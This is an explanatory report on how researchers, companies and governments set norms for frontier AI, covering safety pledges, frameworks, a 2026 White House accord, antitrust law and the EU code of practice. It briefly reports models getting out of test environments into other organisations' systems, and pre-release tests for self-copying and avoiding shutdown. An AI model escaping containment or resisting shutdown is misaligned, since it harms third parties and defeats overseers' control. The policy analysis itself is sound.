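# How researchers, companies and governments set norms for frontier AI development

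## What frontier AI norms are and how expert advice reaches governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A norm is a shared expectation about how developers of these models should behave, such as what they test before a release, what they disclose, and when they hold a model back. These norms range from habits among engineers to laws. Scientists, companies and governments have been working them out together, mostly since 2023.

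Definitions of frontier AI vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier developers as companies that train frontier models from scratch or significantly extend the capabilities of existing ones, and notes that many other definitions exist. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

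### The forms a norm takes

The loosest norms are customs. Developers of leading models usually test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, before release, and several did so before any law required it. In a pledge, or voluntary commitment, a company publicly promises to follow such a practice. Leading companies made a set of pledges to the White House in July 2023. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

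A technical standard describes a method in enough detail for different firms to carry it out in the same way. The C2PA specification, for instance, defines how software attaches a record of origin to images, including AI-generated ones. A code of practice is a detailed set of measures that a company may follow to show that it meets a broader duty set by statute. The EU has one for general-purpose AI, and the duties are in the EU AI Act.

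*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a contract, a middle option between a pledge and a statute, as a first step towards outside supervision of AI laboratories. The paper acknowledges that a contract binds only the firms that sign it, and that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, which would keep willing laboratories in the arrangement. For the others, the paper argues that there is no substitute for a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

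The form of a norm also affects who gets a say in it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several governance arrangements on six criteria, including legitimacy and whether the people affected can contest a decision. It finds that the companies' voluntary commitments fail on four criteria, while the EU AI Act is strained on three but fails on none. The paper credits the companies with building more safety testing than any law required, so their low marks mostly concern who authorised the rules.

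### Why governments need outsiders

Officials who want to write any of these norms start at a disadvantage because the companies hold the models, the computing power and much of the technical knowledge. The companies know what data they trained on, what safety problems they found during development and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies keep much of this information private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders can't rebuild a leading model to check, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The companies also run more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, so even well-equipped universities study models that are behind the frontier.

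Developers also cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release do not reliably show how it will behave afterwards. Companies are the best-informed party a government can ask, but they have a large stake in the answer and only partly understand their own products.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this dependence can go wrong. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry shapes rules to its own benefit. In information capture, a subtler version, firms gain influence by controlling the technical information that regulators rely on, or by submitting so much of it that nobody else can keep up. Some researchers think the process starts earlier, when AI companies fund academic work, sponsor academic events and control the data and computing power that academics need. The paper found little evidence that public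 comments alone lead to information capture, but this does not rule out the other routes.

### The channels of advice

Expert advice reaches governments in several ways.

- A government commissions a report, and the experts it appoints review the research and hand over their findings. The *International AI Safety Report* began this way. US states have used committees for similar work, and *Regulating AI* (2026) analyses 18 of the resulting reports.
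- In an expert drafting group, officials set the task and the deadline, and outside specialists write the text. The EU's code of practice came about like this.
- Public comments are open to anyone. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and must consider them before it issues the final version.
- For testimony, legislators call an expert to a hearing and question her on the record. Researchers who study how people use computers have testified in US state senates.
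- Through a secondment or fellowship, a university or company lends a specialist to a government office, or a foundation pays her salary there, and she works as a member of staff for a fixed period.
- Under a testing agreement, a company lets a government institute examine a model, often before release, and the institute's staff report what they find.
- An open letter gathers signatures under a warning or a demand, and its force depends on who signs and how widely the press reports it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence cites one that researchers prepared at a meeting in Puerto Rico, which called for work on the social benefit of AI as well as on its capability.
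- Unofficial talks, or Track 2 dialogues, bring together scientists from different countries who have no authority to negotiate. At one in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers discussed "red lines" for AI.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists have an advantage in such talks because they are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are. It also warns that some scientists bring political bias to their work, and that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame "independent" experts to suit their own ends.

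### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

Advice through any of these channels may rest on very different amounts of scientific work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes three tasks that policy debates tend to conflate. Producing evidence means generating information by transparent, replicable and sound methods. Synthesis means collecting and weighing that evidence so decision-makers can use it. Forming consensus means establishing what experts in a field generally agree on, given the evidence so far.

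Researchers can measure how well training compute predicts dangerous capabilities, and others can summarize all such studies, but a legislator who read all of this work would still not know whether the field endorses a compute threshold. Bommasani finds that researchers are divided. Some think compute thresholds work if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual harm.

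Many researchers produce evidence about AI, but basic facts, such as what people use AI models for, remain scarce. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best available synthesis of the evidence. He found no established process for building consensus, though he wrote before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI. He doubts that international summits can build it, because their discussions stay shallow and their agenda changes with politics. In 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk. At the 2025 Paris summit her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety.

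Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. The panel's authors reach agreement through debate, without a vote. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty on a fixed scale and record dissenting comments. A known drawback is that experts agree most easily on the expected outcome, so extreme possibilities get less attention. This is a problem for AI, where experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

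### The evidence dilemma and the adviser's role

Governments often have to decide before any of this work is finished. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is acute in AI because capabilities change quickly and studies of their effects take time. More research eases it, but someone still has to judge which mistake would be worse, and that is partly a question of values.

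The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described different roles that experts can play in policymaking, and Tran and colleagues adapt two of them. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a particular policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen the range of options. For example, an advocate might argue for a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A broker would compare compute with test results, company size and number of users, and explain what each measure would cover and miss.

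These roles indicate little about a person's honesty. An advocate can report the evidence accurately, and a broker still chooses which options to list. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, but its 2026 edition covers only emerging risks at the frontier. That choice excluded topics such as copyright and environmental impact, which the first edition had covered.

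### The recombinant DNA precedent

People who want scientists to set the rules for a new technology usually cite the 1974 pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. Molecular biologists had learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might escape the laboratory carrying a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who had already shelved one such experiment, convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter printed in *Science* that July, the group asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,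 1973-1980*.

The conference met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and put it to a vote on the last morning. The statement said that most work should resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier work. Four or five people, including James Watson, voted against it. The next day a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

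Full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4). They also assigned a level of biological containment. The upper levels required bacteria so weakened that hardly any could survive outside the laboratory.

The field was small enough for Berg to settle the final invitation list himself, which helped. Public funding helped even more. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold support, so within a day it could enforce a text that had no legal force. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, gives more weight to trust, which he thinks the scientists earned by raising the alarm about their own work and letting reporters watch them argue. Self-interest also played a part. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared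 that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Legislators did propose restrictions, and none became law, though Fredrickson describes half a decade of hearings, town meetings and court cases before the dispute calmed down.

Critics object to the guest list and the agenda. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. The participants limited their discussion to laboratory hazards and left out biological warfare, genetic screening, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg answers that those issues were still far off and that the scientists first had to deal with the danger they had raised themselves.

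Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes the commercial interests involved. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew of the effort. In the commercial race to clone insulin that followed, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the new rules. Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology, whereas the National Library of Medicine calls the guidelines effective. Both may be right, because the hazards turned out to be minimal and the rules never had to stop a dangerous experiment that somebody badly wanted to do.

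Berg himself doubted that the model would work again in disputes involving economic self-interest and conflicting values, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified food. Disputes over frontier AI involve both, and the field has no public funder in the position the NIH held.

### From the Asilomar principles to Bletchley

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, one of which calls for constructive exchange between researchers and policymakers. This time no agency was ready to turn the text into rules.

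| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Researchers at Asilomar agree on 23 AI principles |
| May 2019 | Member countries of the OECD adopt principles for trustworthy AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI |
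| July 2023 | Leading companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

The March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause drew far more signatures than Paul Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, but no leading laboratory paused. The companies were privately funded and competing with one another, and the signatories had no grants to withhold.

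Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government hosted ministers, company heads and researchers at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration. It identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and threats to cybersecurity, and acknowledged wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. The summit also gave Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues the mandate for their report, and Britain used it to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In summer 2024, Chatham House complained that a handful of states, companies and "technology thought leaders" still dominated such gatherings.

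## Company safety pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, outside researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities proposed that developers name such capabilities in advance and commit to safeguards for each. Companies wrote this approach into their own policies within months, and sixteen of them made the same commitment to governments in Seoul in May 2024. The pledge that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 omits this commitment and relies on auditors and board committees instead.

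### The evaluators' proposal

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a small Californian research group now called METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release to see whether the model could earn money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. It could not, but nobody had decided what OpenAI should do if a later model could.

In September 2023, ARC Evals proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company states what level of capability its current precautions can handle. It also describes signs that a model has exceeded that level, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests for them at set points during training. If a test finds any of these signs, the company must pause unless it has stronger precautions ready.

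ARC Evals argued that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on the policy. Sceptics lose little by agreeing, because the expensive measures begin only if a test finds a dangerous capability. But the policy works only if tests can detect a capability before it does harm, and if a company will stop while its rivals continue.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind a week before ARC Evals described the general idea. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based on laboratory biosafety levels much like the NIH's P1 to P4. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and recommended including this kind of scaling policy. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

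### The White House commitments of July 2023

Earlier, in July 2023, the Biden administration had announced safety pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pledges did not include the evaluators' thresholds and were not binding. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, they applied only to future models more capable than those already available.

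The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous capabilities, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The remaining commitments were to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

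In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, welcomed the companies' pledge to test for biological, cyber and self-replication abilities and hoped that binding measures would follow. The pledges left open what a company should do about a bad test result. A company could find that its model helped with weapons and release it anyway without breaking its promise to test.

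Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Some of the newcomers, such as Adobe and Palantir, did not train frontier models, so parts of the commitments did not fit them well.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

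The British and South Korean governments obtained a stricter promise from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless reduced, and would explain how the company planned to stay below them. A company that could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds would not develop or deploy that model.

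The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies signed later. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, highlighting that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had promised to hold back models in the extreme case.

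Governments had now adopted the evaluators' idea, including the pause, but they let companies set the thresholds, and the companies set them differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly define theirs by what a model can do, such as give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That threshold is harder to reach, because a model doesn't cross it if a rival's model already offers the same help.

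The frameworks changed how some companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened the security of the model's weights. Two months later OpenAI applied its own biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, also as a precaution. Both companies acted before they had proof of danger, as the evaluators had asked, and neither had to give up a release.

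Legislators later built on the companies' safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice calls for one, and a California law requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledges. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit only for conduct that a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on model weight security, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

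A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it, and some have a fair reason for silence, since details of a defence can help a thief. But the public cannot tell such a company from one that has done nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should report on their own initiative how they meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify. They also say the commitments are too vague to score clearly and do not account for the many firms that build on other firms' models.

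The closest equivalent for the Seoul commitments is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, which grades the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

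Almost every framework lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept. Most also did not specify the capabilities at which development would pause, although the most striking part of the Seoul text was a promise to stop in the extreme case. The percentages in the two studies are not comparable. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct, and a company could fully follow even a weak framework, whereas Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of the plans by a demanding standard.

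Some companies were also late. By the end of 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were still missing from the list of companies with a published framework. xAI had a draft ready for the Paris summit but did not publish a final version until August 2025. That month, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the safety information only later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The governments that collected the pledges had not appointed anyone to settle such disputes.

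### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind, and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. That promise had set the policy apart from an ordinary statement of good intentions.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The science of testing had also proved weaker than the company expected in 2023, and its tests often could not show whether a model was above or below a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to act, but the US government had not done so. Some of the safeguards it had tentatively planned for later levels, especially against theft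 by states, were probably beyond the ability of any single company.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

Chris Painter of METR, the group that had proposed these policies, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A harsher statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that their main complaint was that the company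 warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

The critics have a good point about the competitive argument. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company. The argument about testing is stronger, because a threshold that nobody can measure gives little protection. But the difficulty of measuring is also a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had treated it as one when it released Claude Opus 4.

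By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five developers and found that their most consequential disagreement was over pace. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a dangerous release, and global coordination through a body that could pause or slow releases. Meta rejects review before release and says that the United States could lose its lead with even a month's delay. OpenAI would strengthen the existing federal testing centre but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a model.

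### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration sided with those who did not want to slow AI development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

The accord followed a summer of accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. A stronger federal regulator, one of the leading options for addressing the problem, had little support at the White House. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President J.D. Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating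 them.

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to have drafted President Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) says he began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before the pledge. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he pitched it at that dinner, held for China's president Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

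Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges. No university, evaluator, scientific body or foreign developer signed.

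Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
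2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside check. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. Board oversight. An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees to it that problems are fixed.

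The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at signing | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Danger thresholds set in advance | No | Yes, by each company | No |
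| Promise to stop in the extreme case | No | Yes | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Red-teaming by outsiders | Each company explains its own arrangements | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Deadline at signing | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None |

The accord is stronger than the two earlier pledges on organisation, because neither of them provided for a board committee or for an auditor to review a company's controls as a whole. It is weaker on substance, because none of its four commitments specifies a result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works without judging whether the company should release the model.

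The commitments also reflect Meta's preferences. They omit government review before release, which Zuckerberg opposes, and Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors to companies at random, which would stop a firm from choosing a friendly one. But the third commitment goes further than Meta had gone alone, since Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Zuckerberg's policy essay.

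### Deadlines and the task force

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. In mid-October, the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

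On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that companies must publish their process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter.

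The wording is softer for the board committees, which the companies only "aim" to convene by the end of January to review compliance, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. She also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline with a signed contract, a staff list and a plan.

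### What a "morally binding" pledge is worth

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The best argument for this approach is speed. The accord went from an idea at dinner to six signatures in about a week, whereas Congress would have taken months or years to pass a statute, if it passed one at all. A pledge is also easier to revise as the technology changes, and governments with little technical staff can use it to learn which measures are practical. The voluntary frameworks promised in Seoul, for example, gave lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento something to work from.

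A public promise can also have legal effects. The FTC may act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that advertises an independent audit but never commissions one would risk FTC action. Employees and journalists can hold a company to what it promised, too.

The accord contains no penalty for noncompliance, and the companies set the standards by which auditors will judge them. The record of the 2023 pledges is discouraging because companies scored worst on the security of their model weights, where outsiders could see least. Most of what the accord asks for also happens inside the company, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The FTC could in principle apply some pressure, but its chairman helps run the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he would have to declare a failure in his own project.

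The accord's significance depends largely on whether it leads to a law or replaces one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that its supporters interpret it differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will mainly have reduced the pressure for something stronger. Publishing the audits would be an easy way to test how committed the companies are.

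### Why antitrust law gets in the way

A company that fears falling behind if it slows down could agree with its rivals that they will all slow down, but American competition law makes such agreements risky.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement. A company that slows down for its own reasons breaks no law, even if it watches the others closely. But a court may infer an agreement from meetings and messages, together with conduct that would make little sense for a firm acting alone.

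The court then decides how strictly to judge the restraint. It condemns price-fixing, market division and plain limits on output without hearing the firms' reasons. For most other arrangements it applies the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff shows that the restraint harms competition and the firms respond with its benefits to competition. The plaintiff may then reply that a milder restraint could have achieved the same benefits.

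US antitrust law leaves little room for safety arguments. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that argument to Congress. A joint promise by AI companies to stop training above some threshold looks a lot like a limit on output, and companies defending it would have to explain why the 1978 ruling does not apply. If they lost, private plaintiffs could claim three times their damages. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest antitrust violations as crimes.

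Companies that meet at the White House's invitation can still face antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The regular meetings on standards under the 2026 accord would need the same care as any other meeting of competitors.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even where the legal case is weak. He lists what laboratories could do together: test one another's models, report accidents and near-misses, exchange safety methods, share computing power for safety work, build models for evaluation, set technical standards, and pause when a model crosses a threshold. Testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, carries little legal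 risk because it limits nobody's output. An agreed pause carries the most risk because it would limit output.

Exchanging information falls in between, because a conversation about a new attack on chatbots can drift into launch dates or prices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has tried to prevent this with an agreement made in March 2025. Under it, members may share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples that an outsider could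 check.

Felstead wants Congress to give safety cooperation clearer protection, modelled on existing laws on joint research and information sharing. Under a 1993 law, for example, firms that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages, and courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason. He also wants regulators to say which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in 2024. That year the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that such collaboration can benefit consumers.

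### The proposed standards body and the subscribers' lawsuit

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it.

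His essay set off talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Gold's September report, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* found that the talks were under way before Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against the idea a couple of weeks before he drafted the accord.

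Google has since proposed a detailed version, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which companies would pay for and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to the organisation that it had met the requirements, and officials would have no general power to block the release. Google's plan also includes annual audits, which Pielemeier and colleagues say established audit firms would carry out, at first checking mainly whether a company had followed its own process.

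Government supervision matters for competition as well as credibility, because when an industry writes its own standards, the largest firms may write them to keep others out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association to block approval of plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, might object similarly to a safety standard that only a company with full control of its model could meet. A statute could require the standards body to hear their objections and could specify which of its decisions are exempt from antitrust law.

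On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered into an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

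The subscribers will struggle to prove their case if public statements are their only evidence. Several executives can favour the same policy without having agreed to anything, and American law gives companies wide protection when they lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Private messages about who would slow down, and by how much, would be stronger evidence of an agreement.

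In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing and accident reports, where the law is already fairly permissive and companies mainly need reassurance. It would help less with an agreed pause, because guidance from the FTC or the Justice Department does not bind a court or stop a subscriber from suing. Companies would still need Congress to permit a joint slowdown or a regulator to order one.

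## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union regulates frontier AI through the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and heavier duties on the few whose models could cause large-scale harm. It leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate and fine companies that break the rules. Its first inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

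### Why the Act left the detail to a code

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act contain most of the duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Neither article specifies which tests to run, who should run them, or how bad a result must be to delay a release.

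European standards bodies usually write harmonised standards that set out how to comply with EU product safety law, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Standards take years to agree, and the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. The code covers the period from then until standards are ready, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*.

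Article 56 of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules. That gave companies a reason to cooperate, since they would have less influence over rules the Commission wrote alone.

Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another adequate way to show that it meets them. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only the standard creates a legal presumption that the company complies.

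The Commission may also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The German news site The Decoder suggested in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* that this would make the code's measures law. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, have taken the lesser step of confirming that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

### How the experts drafted the code

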